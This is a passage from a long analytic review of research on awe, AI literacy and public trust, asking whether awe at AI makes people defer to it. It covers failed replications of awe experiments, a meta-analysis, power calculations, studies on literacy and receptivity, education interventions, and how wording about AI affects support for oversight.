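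Among participants, 76% rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures may overstate how gullible people were, because the typical rating was exactly in the middle, and many people may have chosen it to show that they couldn't tell. Their answers also had no consequences for them.

People also spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement, a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0, but were no better at recognising words from it afterwards. A respected source therefore did not make people read less carefully, and may have made them try a little harder to find a meaning, as Sperber's student does.

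The experiment does not show whether the scientist made the nonsense more credible or the guru made it less so, because nobody read a version without a source. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which attributing nonsense to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama made it seem more profound than giving it no author. The experiment also does not show that a statement's obscurity adds to its credibility, since both statements were equally obscure. To test the guru effect properly, researchers would also need to attribute clear statements to the same source. The closest evidence Hoogeveen and colleagues discuss comes from experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience or meaningless equations made claims seem better, but only to people without training in those fields.

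Hoogeveen and colleagues did not measure awe, and their result can be explained without it. The scientist was a fictional man called Edward K. Leal or Saul J. Adrian, whom participants had no particular reason to revere. The researchers attribute the result to a general view of scientists as competent and well-meaning, and argue that it makes sense to rely on a source's reputation when one cannot judge a claim directly. In a separate survey of 117,191 people, respondents trusted scientists more than traditional healers in 140 of 143 countries.

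The same could happen with AI if people regarded AI systems as they regard scientists and could not assess the systems' output. People would probably need to trust the intentions of the systems, or of the companies behind them, as well as the systems' competence.

Researchers could test whether awe makes people defer to an AI system more than its reputation for competence alone would. They could give everyone the same figures for the system's accuracy in medicine, then show half of them a breathtaking film of the system composing a symphony and the other half a dull film with the same information about the symphony. If the first group felt more awe and accepted more meaningless medical advice, but both groups gave the same estimate of the system's medical accuracy, respect for competence could not easily explain the difference.

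## Whether the awe experiments replicate

When researchers repeated several well-known awe experiments with larger samples, most of the effects did not reappear. Yet the average effect across hundreds of pooled results on awe and helpful behaviour is fairly large. These findings can both be true, but given both, only a few claims about awe are strong enough to support an argument about AI.

### Six attempts to repeat the experiments

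Marianna Graziosi and colleagues suspected that awe makes people kinder and more satisfied with life because it makes them see intention in events, but they could not reproduce the effects they hoped to explain. *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, published in September 2026, reports six studies. The first three, from 2018 and January 2019, were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with deliberately changed methods. The other three, from 2025, were direct replications, each copying one original experiment as closely as possible but with about 2.5 times as many people.

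The fourth column of the table gives the share of the variation in people's reported awe that came from the group they were in. By convention, 14% or more is large.

| Study | Source of awe | Participants | Variation in awe explained | Effects on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film of Yosemite | 625, online | 25% | None, except slightly higher life satisfaction than after a dull film |
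| 2 | Writing about awe in nature | 570, online | 15% | None |
| 3 | Virtual flight from a campus building into space | 91 students | 9% | None |
| 4 | The original *Planet Earth* film | 300, online | 30% | No overall effect on belief in God or supernatural control |
| 5 | Writing about an awe-inspiring natural scene | 188, online | 31% | Stronger sense of "something greater"; no clear effect on ethical choices |
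| 6 | Story about climbing the Eiffel Tower | 263, online | 1% (not significant) | None |

The clearest failure to replicate is in agency detection. The first two studies reused Valdesolo and Graham's number-string task. Combining the reported averages for the awe and neutral groups gives a difference of almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Awe-inducing films and memories therefore have little or no effect on this task. Valdesolo and Graham reported that their effects replicated within their own five studies, but all five were small.

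The first two studies are a weaker test of whether awe makes people kind. They used a questionnaire about habits, with statements such as "I can help others best when people are watching me", and a four-minute film is unlikely to change anyone's habits. Participants also answered many questions in a fixed order, so their awe may have faded before the later ones. The virtual reality study measured helping directly, by counting how many dropped pens people picked up, but it had only about 30 people per group.

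The direct replications produced more mixed results than the word "failed" suggests. In Study 4, average belief in supernatural control was 4.75 after the awe film, 4.39 after funny clips of animals and 3.99 after a news interview. The difference between the awe film and the interview was about 0.3 standard deviations and statistically significant on its own (*p* = .028). The awe film and the funny clips did not differ significantly, so any pleasant film might have had the same effect. Graziosi and colleagues also describe an in-person replication with about 300 people on a college campus, which Valdesolo helped to run. It found no effect, even when the researchers compared awe only with the interview.

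Study 5 repeated the experiment by Piff and colleagues on written memories and ethical choices. The awe group scored 4.26 out of 7, the pride group 4.06 and the neutral group 3.83. The awe and neutral groups differed by about 0.35 standard deviations, but with 55 to 75 people in each group, the margin of error is about as large. The true effect could be zero or the 0.55 implied by the averages in the original experiment, so the result is inconclusive.

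Study 6 could not test the effects of awe because its story did not produce any. People who imagined looking out over Paris rated their awe at 2.76 out of 7, and those who imagined climbing an ordinary tower rated theirs at 2.48. Even in the original experiment, by Rudd, Vohs and Aaker (2012), the story explained only 4% of the variation in awe. Griskevicius and colleagues had students imagine the same view before reading the Harvard professor's essay. If their story produced as little awe, something else may have made the students harder to persuade.

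Across all six studies, Graziosi and colleagues count 33 outcomes, three of which differed significantly in at least one comparison. Chance alone would produce one or two. One of the three was the sense of something greater, which is arguably part of awe rather than an effect of it.

### The humility result

The humility research, which gives some support to the argument for deference, has also had a failed replication. *A Replication Study to Evaluate the Effects of Awe on Humility* (Bertrand, Kimmel and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the original experiments with 94 students at McGill University. Half watched a two-minute video that zoomed out from Earth across the universe, and half watched one about building a fence. All the students then had two minutes to describe their strengths and weaknesses as if to someone they had just met.

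In the original experiment, people listed fewer strengths after the awe video. The McGill students listed slightly more, and the balance between strengths and weaknesses was almost the same in both groups. However, the timer cut some students off before they reached their weaknesses. The researchers could not calculate a balance for anyone who listed no weaknesses, which left 71 people in the main comparison. A study that size would detect an effect as large as the original, about half a standard deviation, only about 60% of the time.

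The failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but the evidence for it was not strong either. In the original experiment, how much awe people reported did not predict how humble their descriptions were. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, the original paper's entry in the online atlas of replications, lists only the McGill replication.

The humility research has somewhat better support. *Affective, cognitive, and environmental inductions of humility and intellectual humility* (Krumrei Mancuso, Trammell and Harriger, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 998 people. In the first, pleasant self-transcendent emotions, which include awe and gratitude, increased intellectual humility. Gratitude stood out as a predictor, so it is unclear how much awe contributed.

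### The pooled results

The strongest evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*, which combined 620 results from 110 papers. Of those results, 161 were correlations from surveys, which averaged 0.37. The other 459 came from experiments, in which awe increased prosocial behaviour by an average of 0.59 standard deviations.

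The correlations are weak evidence of what awe does, because people who describe themselves as full of wonder may also describe themselves as kind, whether or not one causes the other. The average correlation was 0.39 when the surveys asked people about themselves, but 0.23 when they measured behaviour in a laboratory task. *Feeling small but still connected* reports a correlation without a matching experimental effect. Among 473 people, those more prone to awe were also more compassionate toward themselves. But in two experiments, with 483 and 377 people, reflecting on an experience of awe did not increase self-compassion.

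The experiments are better evidence, but their results vary widely. The average effect was 0.75 in collectivist cultures, mainly China, and 0.28 in individualist ones such as the United States. It was 1.12 for behaviour that benefits the environment and 0.44 for behaviour that benefits an individual. It was 0.34 for helping in real situations, such as picking up pens, and about 0.6 for questionnaires and laboratory tasks. This last difference may arise because participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Some of the McGill students guessed the hypothesis.

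Lin and colleagues also define prosocial behaviour broadly enough to include some behaviours that look more like deference than kindness. They searched for studies of trust and compliance as well as helping and donating, and they included a thesis on awe and advice-taking and work by Prade and Saroglou (2023) reporting that awe makes people conform more to majority opinion. But they also list a survey of 309 people in China on awe, compliance and obedience with a correlation of −0.21, which suggests that awe-prone people complied less. An average over such different behaviours cannot show whether awe makes people defer.

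Another meta-analysis, of 84 studies with 17,801 participants, found that awe affected people's feelings, judgement and behaviour, compared with both neutral conditions and other pleasant emotions. But this general effect on judgement does not show that any particular effect is reliable, including the ones that failed to replicate.

### Publication bias

A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if studies that found no effect are missing from it, a problem called publication bias. Lin and colleagues used four methods to look for it. Funnel plots and Egger's regression show whether small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies that found little or no effect were missing. Trim and fill estimates what the average effect would be if the missing studies were included. The fail-safe number is how many unseen studies with no effect would make the average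 non-significant.

All four have limits. Small studies can report larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using more intense experiences. The fail-safe number can be very large even when the average effect is much too high, because it only indicates whether the effect is distinguishable from zero.

A simpler check is to compare published and unpublished results. Just over half of the experimental results were unpublished, many of them from student theses, and their average effect was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for published results. Journals' preference for positive findings therefore can't explain the whole effect. But a student can still inflate an effect by trying several analyses and writing up only the one that worked.

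### How many people an experiment needs

Small samples can produce impressive effects and then failed replications. Suppose researchers compare two groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

*n* = 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference in standard deviations, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*). The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for an 80% chance of reaching it. Solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², or about 16/*d*².

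| True effect | Where the figure comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Lin and colleagues, collectivist cultures | 28 |
| 0.59 | Lin and colleagues, all experiments | 46 |
| 0.34 | Lin and colleagues, helping in real situations | 138 |
| 0.28 | Lin and colleagues, individualist cultures | 204 |
| 0.2 | A small effect | 400 |
| 0.1 | A very small effect | 1,600 |

The earlier studies that Graziosi and colleagues tested had 107 participants on average, usually split into two or three groups. Groups of that size are adequate if awe's effect size is about 0.6 but much too small if it is 0.2.

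The first persuasion experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues had even smaller groups. It divided 398 students among seven kinds of memory and two sets of arguments, so only about 30 people read the weak arguments in each emotional state. An experiment with groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If the true effect of awe were 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting an effect that size would take almost 180 people per group.

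Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 30 people per group, a difference has to be at least half a standard deviation to count as significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations. About six in every hundred such experiments would find a significant increase, and the estimates from those six would average about 0.6. If only those six reached a meta-analysis, it would report an effect close to the one Lin and colleagues found, and nearly every careful replication would fail. The unpublished results suggest that the selection is not that severe, but milder selection could still have inflated the average considerably.

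The results could also conflict without any bias, because awe may have large effects in some settings and none in others. In the data from Lin and colleagues, effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is as large as the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal curve, the true effect is zero or negative in about one study in six. So one experiment can fail to replicate even if the average effect across hundreds is positive.

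The two largest replications each had nearly 200 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.29. They would probably have found an effect as large as the average in individualist cultures, if their questionnaire could measure it. Since the meta-analysis, *The influence of awe on prosociality* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has reported five studies, using surveys, diaries and experiments, in which awe predicted prosocial behaviour.

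### Whether the awe was too weak

Researchers who believe in the original effects can argue that a short film on a laptop evokes less awe than seeing the Grand Canyon. Graziosi and colleagues take this possibility seriously, though they also think the original results may have been false positives from small samples. They compare brief inductions to "micro" doses of a psychedelic drug and suggest that researchers may need "macro" doses, such as a religious ritual or a psychedelic experience.

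There is some evidence for this. The *Planet Earth* film explained 47% of the variation in awe in the original experiment but only 30% online, where people may have been half-watching. In the replications, people who reported more awe also tended to score higher on several other measures, but people who are easily moved by a film may differ from others in many ways.

The evidence against it seems stronger to me than the evidence for it.

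Inattentive online participants can't explain why the campus replication found no effect, because it had none. At McGill, the video explained 45% of the variation in awe, close to the original figure for *Planet Earth*, but humility did not change. If films are too weak to have these effects, it is hard to see why they worked in the original experiments.

The reply would not help much with AI anyway. Someone who marvels at a chatbot's answer between emails is probably getting a micro dose too. These experiments are a poor guide to what people do after a macro dose, which a mathematician may get when she watches a machine settle a problem she has worked on for twenty years.

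### Which findings can still serve as premises

Some findings are solid enough to build on, at least for awe at nature:

- Films, written memories and virtual reality make people feel awe. Short stories may not.
- Awe usually makes people feel smaller, though not, as Edwards found, insignificant. Study 5 reproduced a version of the small self, and Cavallaro, Church and colleagues (2025), in *Complex effects of awe on meaning in life and true self-knowledge*, found it in two more experiments.
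- Awe probably makes people somewhat more helpful on average, though the effect may be small in individualist cultures and any single experiment may miss it.

The claims that awe makes people see intention in random events, or believe more in supernatural control, should not serve as premises. The claim that awe makes people humble should not either, until somebody tests it with a few hundred people. The claim that awe helps people reject weak arguments is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on two experiments with small groups, and one of the experiments used a kind of story that may not produce awe.

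The argument for deference therefore lacks good evidence for its second step, that awe lowers people's confidence in their own judgement. There is slightly better evidence for the corresponding step in the argument for caution, that awe shows people their understanding is inadequate. In the virtual reality study, people who flew up into space rated their need for accommodation at 4.68 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for those who sat in a plain white room. However, the study did not test whether participants then examined anything more carefully.

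## Why people who find AI magical are more willing to use it

Most experiments on awe so far have involved awe at mountains, forests or the night sky. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured awe at AI itself. They found that people who knew less about AI were more in awe of it and more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. But only one of their seven studies measured awe, and none tested whether people accept AI's mistakes.

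Longoni said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025) that the project began with a test of AI knowledge the researchers had written for a different paper. To check that the test worked, they looked at whether it predicted willingness to use AI. They expected people who knew more about AI to be more willing to use it. 64% of the 301 people they polled online expected the same, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more. But people who knew more tended to be less willing to use AI, and the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study.

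### Two tests of AI literacy

AI literacy here means how much a person objectively knows about AI. Tully and colleagues wrote one test themselves, with 25 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as training data, deepfakes and online privacy. For a second test, they had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the basis of AI literacy. People had to identify, for example, which of four things does not use AI (a basic calculator) and how supervised machine learning algorithms learn (from labelled data).

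Some of the questions are closer to matters of opinion. One asks what AI typically excels at, and the correct answer is pattern recognition, while creativity is marked wrong. Someone who thinks AI is very creative therefore loses a point for literacy, and is probably also happier to let AI write a funny story. Questions like this could create part of the link between lower literacy and greater willingness to use AI. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the link also appeared when Tully and colleagues counted only the technical questions.

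### The seven studies

Almost every study measured AI receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI or to have it used, in a different way. The last column below, calculated from the reported test statistics, shows how much of the variation in receptivity literacy accounted for. In the first six studies, lower literacy went with higher receptivity.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Variation explained by literacy |
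|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | 36% |
| 2 | 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | 5% |
| 3 | 401 adults | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 adults | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 adults | Agreement with the same statements as in Study 1 | 0.5% |
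| 6 | 1,099 adults | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 adults | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks | Direction depended on the task |

Study 1 has the largest figure but is the least informative about individuals. It measured literacy with an index of each country's AI talent, which counts things like AI-related job titles and programming activity. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Richer countries also have more engineers, and controlling for national development cut the estimated effect by about 40%.

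In Tully and colleagues' Study 3, people with higher AI literacy also tended to have more general knowledge, such as history and geography (a correlation of 0.51). But the link between AI literacy and AI use remained after they controlled for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology, desire for autonomy and gender.

### Magic, awe and fear

Study 4 tested whether people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. Participants took the 25-question test and then rated seven statements about AI, including that it "seems like wizardry" and "seems to conjure answers out of thin air". They also said whether they would prefer a human or an AI algorithm to invent a recipe, design a business plan, suggest what to do on a date, train new employees and think up a funny story.

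For every ten more questions people answered correctly, their preference moved about one point towards the human on a seven-point scale, and their rating of AI as magical fell by 0.9 points. The sense of magic seems to have explained only part of the link between correct answers and preference, roughly 10% to 30% based on the researchers' estimates.

Study 5 added a measure of awe. Participants thought about the AI behind products and services and rated four statements:

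- "I experience feelings of awe"
- "I feel that I am witness to something grand"
- "I perceive vastness and I feel my jaw drop"
- "I have goosebumps and gasp"

The scale's statements cover vastness and physical sensations but leave out the small self and the need for accommodation. The statements about magic come close to the need for accommodation because they describe something the person cannot explain. The scale also doesn't distinguish a thrilled gasp from a frightened one.

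Participants separately rated their fear of AI, using statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans", and how capable they thought AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Change for each extra correct answer (of 17) | Variation explained by literacy |
|---|---|---|
| AI as magical | −0.13 | 4.5% |
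| Awe at AI | −0.14 | 4.4% |
| Fear of AI | −0.09 | 1.3% |
| AI's capability | +0.07 | 2.4% |
| Receptivity to AI | −0.04 | 0.5% |

On average, people who knew less about AI were more awed by it and more afraid of it, though these averages cannot show whether the same individuals felt both. Fear and doubts about AI's capability should make people less receptive to it, which may be why the overall link between knowing less and being receptive was so weak. The link became stronger when Tully and colleagues controlled for these fears and doubts.

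The study also measured receptivity loosely, using four statements that didn't cover whether a person wanted to use AI. One was that AI products "will profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years, and a person who dreads that change could agree. The others were that AI makes life easier, has more benefits than drawbacks, and comes from companies as trustworthy as any others.

### What the mediation analysis can show

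Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI find it more magical, that this sense of magic makes them feel awe, and that awe makes them receptive to AI. They tested this with serial mediation, which estimates how strongly each step is associated with the next and multiplies the estimates.

The first step in the chain comes from the table, where each extra correct answer went with 0.13 points less magic. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of magic went with 0.8 points more awe, and each point of awe with 0.3 points more receptivity. The chain would then account for a drop in receptivity of 0.13 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.03 points, for each extra correct answer. Tully and colleagues recalculated the actual product in 10,000 random resamples of their data. The middle 95% of results lay between 0.02 and 0.05, so the product is unlikely to be zero.

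But the method assumes the order of the steps. The same correlations could arise if people who enjoy using AI come to find it awe-inspiring. General enthusiasm for AI could also produce them, since an enthusiast will tend to agree that AI is magical, that it gives them goosebumps and that it makes life easier, even if none of these opinions causes the others. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of the metaphors people use for AI, has the same limitation. People who compared AI to a god, a brain or a library trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it, but the comparison may express their trust rather than cause it.

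Tully and colleagues came closest to varying awe itself in an extra experiment with 1,032 Americans, reported in an appendix. Half read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music, and the other half read about its "practical and efficient" world. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday.

The only direct test of the theory gave it no clear support. The magical description raised the average by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, and didn't significantly change the link between literacy and receptivity. However, the researchers didn't measure awe, so the description may not have produced any, and a paragraph of advertising copy seems unlikely to awe many people.

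### Which tasks people would give to AI

In Study 7, Tully and colleagues varied the task instead. They reasoned that AI seems magical when it does something that people think requires distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or a personality. They wrote ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field, with one task that seems to require these qualities and one that doesn't. The journalism tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources, and the health care tasks were counselling dying patients and analysing test results. Each participant rated only one kind of task.

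People with lower AI literacy were again more receptive to AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but they were less receptive to it for the other tasks.

This is what the theory predicts, but Study 7 did not measure magic or awe. A simpler explanation is that people who know more about AI may have clearer ideas about what it is good for. The results imply that the preference for AI was about 1.7 points stronger for the less human tasks than for the human ones among people who scored one standard deviation above average, but only 0.6 points stronger among people one standard deviation below. High scorers would then resemble a supervisor who treats different outputs differently, while low scorers would treat them much the same. That difference could matter for oversight even if awe had nothing to do with it.

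### Which tools people had tried

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3, the only one of the seven studies that asked individuals what they had actually used. The original analysis averaged use across five kinds of tool: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. Inouzhe Valdes confirmed the overall link but found that it came mostly from the tools other than writing assistants.

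For those four, the odds of having used a tool fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra literacy. The estimated chance of never having used one rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among people with very high scores. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%. That relationship was not statistically significant, but it became significant with the control variables Tully and colleagues had used, so it may not be zero. Low scorers seem to have tried a wider range of AI products, which is different from depending heavily on a chatbot.

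Careless answers might explain some of this pattern. A person who clicks at random gets about 4 of the 17 literacy questions right, and the lowest score in Study 3 was 1. That person also has an 80% chance of reporting that they have used a given tool, because only one of the five possible answers is "never". For each of the four less common tools, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it, so random clicking would make low scorers look unusually keen on these tools. It would have little effect on the figures for writing assistants, which about two-thirds of participants had used. Random answers could also contribute to the reversal in Study 7, because they average near the middle of the scale whatever the task.

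Carelessness is unlikely to fully explain the link. In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues turned away people who failed simple attention checks, and in Study 6 they also excluded anyone who admitted answering at random, but the link remained.

### Using AI without deferring to it

None of the seven studies gave people wrong outputs to accept or reject, so none could measure over-reliance. People who are willing to use AI have more opportunities to over-rely on it, but they may rarely do so.

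In Study 2, students chose among five options for each assignment, from not using the chatbot at all to submitting its work as written. The second-highest option was to let it complete the assignment but check the facts and fix any errors. A student who chose that counted as more receptive than one who only took ideas from the chatbot, even though she planned to check its work. Tully and colleagues also found that students with lower AI literacy were more likely to use the chatbot at all, but this doesn't show how many would submit its mistakes.

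Deference is an even worse description of the findings, because it involves thinking the source superior. In Study 5, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI but thought it less capable. In a follow-up to Study 6 with 202 people, those with lower literacy also considered it less ethical to give the tasks to AI. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, Tully and colleagues warn that such users may overestimate what AI can do. That is possible in particular cases, but their data do not show it. They also did not ask about regulation, which people who are both awed and afraid might well support.

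Other research on literacy and use points in several directions:

- In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, people with higher AI literacy relied on the AI more.
- *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* found that more literate students were more likely to keep using ChatGPT, partly because they trusted it more. All of them were already users.
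- *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that literacy predicted how students relied on chatbots, with more critical engagement among the more literate, but not how much.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure knowledge of AI differently. Tully and colleagues point out that many studies ask people how much they think they know about AI, and a confident user may rate her knowledge highly without knowing how AI works. The samples also differ. People might try a new product because it seems magical, while those who keep using it have learned what it is good for.

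Awe at AI could still lead to deference by making people doubt themselves. In *To ask is human, to answer divine*, Wang and Huang (2025) propose that people who use generative AI to improve themselves compare themselves with it, which makes them feel awe and think of God, and may leave them feeling like impostors. This is a theoretical model, offered as a set of propositions for others to test.

### Whether explaining AI improves judgement

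Tully and colleagues suggest that teaching people how AI works may make it less appealing because it would seem less magical. This is a prediction, since they measured people's AI literacy but didn't try to change it. They also suggest that companies whose customers know less about AI may benefit from promoting an "aura of magic". Longoni told The Capitol Forum that the findings are descriptive and not a call to prey on people who know less.

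If the prediction is right, education would lead people to use AI less, which could be good or bad. A man who stops asking a chatbot whether his chest pain is serious has probably benefited from the lesson, but if he also stops using it to translate menus, he has given up something useful for nothing. Education improves judgement only if it makes people better at telling good uses and good answers from bad ones.

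In a small experiment, teaching students about ChatGPT's workings and limitations did not reduce their over-reliance on its wrong suggestions. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students either a short general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

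| Text | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Longer explanation | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected right suggestions was statistically significant. Applying signal detection formulas to these averages gives a criterion of 0.51 for the first group and 0.15 for the second, so the longer text made students more willing to reject suggestions. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong suggestions from right ones, was 0.73 in the first group and 0.37 in the second. With so few students the drop may be chance, but sensitivity showed no sign of improving. The text seems to have made students more like Supervisor B, who distrusts the system but can't spot its errors.

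Telling people to be suspicious may not help either. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news release from the German research programme TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified images with the help of an AI system whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

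Hands-on practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and trying again. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information.

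Pupils from the workshop were more selective but didn't give up on the chatbot. They accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, and accepted good prompts almost as often (74.4% and 79.2%). After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The evidence has weaknesses, since the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test.

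Education can also reduce some uses of AI but not others. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Afterwards, they were less willing to ask it questions that would normally need a clinician's interpretation, averaging 2.42 and 2.69 out of 5, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Their willingness to ask lower-risk questions did not change. If people behave as they say they will, a doctor would want this kind of reduction in use.

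People with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. An expert who finds nothing magical about a system may check it less because she is sure she would notice a mistake.

None of these education studies reported whether people's awe had changed, so they cannot show that losing it made anyone more selective or less willing to use AI. People may also still feel awe after learning how AI works. Longoni distinguishes the magic people see when they have no idea how AI could write a poem from the excitement of programmers who know how it works. Someone who learns that a chatbot writes by predicting one piece of text after another may find its poems more astonishing than before.

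## How descriptions of AI affect public trust and support for oversight

Few people have watched an AI system prove a theorem or break into a computer network. Most people hear about such feats from journalists, advertisers, company leaders and campaigners, whose wording may affect whether their audience feels awe. Awe-laden descriptions present AI as enormously powerful and beyond ordinary understanding, often with words such as "godlike", "magical" or "superhuman". In Keltner and Haidt's terms, they suggest both vastness and a need for accommodation.

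Descriptions of AI can be admiring or threatening. A company that promises an AI able to cure every disease invites admiration. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a threatening description when he called superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If such descriptions cause awe at all, admiring ones should cause something close to reverence, and threatening ones should cause threat-based awe, which includes fear and a sense of powerlessness.

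Some researchers put hopeful and fearful descriptions of AI in one category. *WHO and artificial intelligence* calls narratives about human-like machines, superintelligence and extinction "strong" and those about specific applications "weak". "AI could end civilisation" and "AI will make us immortal" are both strong, while "this program reads chest X-rays" is weak.

### Enchanted determinism and criti-hype

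Several critics argue that admiring and threatening descriptions cause the same harm. *Enchanted Determinism* (Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, 2020) describes a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, that makes it sound both magical and certain. It sounds magical because nobody can fully explain how it works, and certain because it supposedly detects patterns with great accuracy. A bank that refuses someone a loan can then claim that the computer's score is right and that no one can explain it. Campolo and Crawford think this shields the people who build and use such systems from responsibility.

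Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a related complaint in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. For example, a campaigner who warns that an app can control people's minds is accepting the company's sales claims about how well its advertising works.

Others worry that dramatic descriptions of AI draw the public's attention away from the present. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said popular stories about AI distract people from understanding what the technology can currently do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of existential risk encourages investment in the industry while people already suffering are ignored. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called such talk "fearmongering",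 though *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial.

The opposite argument is that people regulate only what they take to be powerful. Pharmacists, for example, have to account for every dose of morphine but not for cough sweets. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already treat as their responsibility. If the public thought of AI as a slightly better spellchecker, it would have no reason to demand inspections.

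Both sides agree that describing AI with awe makes people think it is more powerful, but they disagree about what people do next. The critics expect them to trust the system, give up on understanding it or worry about the wrong things, while their opponents expect them to demand control over it. Both could be right, since someone who is cautious about AI as a citizen may still use it carelessly.

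The critics also tend to assume that the descriptions are exaggerated. Calling an AI system a superhuman mathematician was an exaggeration in 2020, but by late 2026 it is close to accurate. This weakens the charge of hype but not the worry about reduced scrutiny, because people may also stop checking a system when they correctly think they cannot follow it.

The five main experiments on these questions measured trust, reliance, fear, excitement or beliefs about AI's abilities. None measured awe, so they test the two arguments only indirectly.

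### Human-like and technical wording

An early worry was that describing AI in human terms makes it seem more capable than it is. Emily Tucker, who directs a centre on privacy and technology at Georgetown University's law school, announced in 2022 that she would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", partly for this reason. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested whether such descriptions make people trust a product more in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024).

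The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like language and one in technical language. An email assistant called Cameron, for instance, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in the first and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the second. For every pair, each of the 954 participants read a pitch in human-like language for one product and a technical one for the other, then chose which product they would trust more.

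People chose the product pitched in human-like language 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%), which is not clearly different from chance. They did prefer human-like language for recommendation services and personal assistants, by about 56% to 44%. They preferred technical language for drones in the first of the two studies.

This is good evidence against a large general effect on stated trust, but weaker evidence about awe. "Intelligent" is a mild word compared with "godlike", and an email assistant lacks the vastness that inspires awe. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair even if they trusted neither, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils.

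Technical wording also had a drawback. One participant, who had read that Cameron used automatic pattern matching, did not realise it was AI and said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Removing the impressive words can therefore make people less cautious if they relied on those words as a warning.

### Machines, tools and companions

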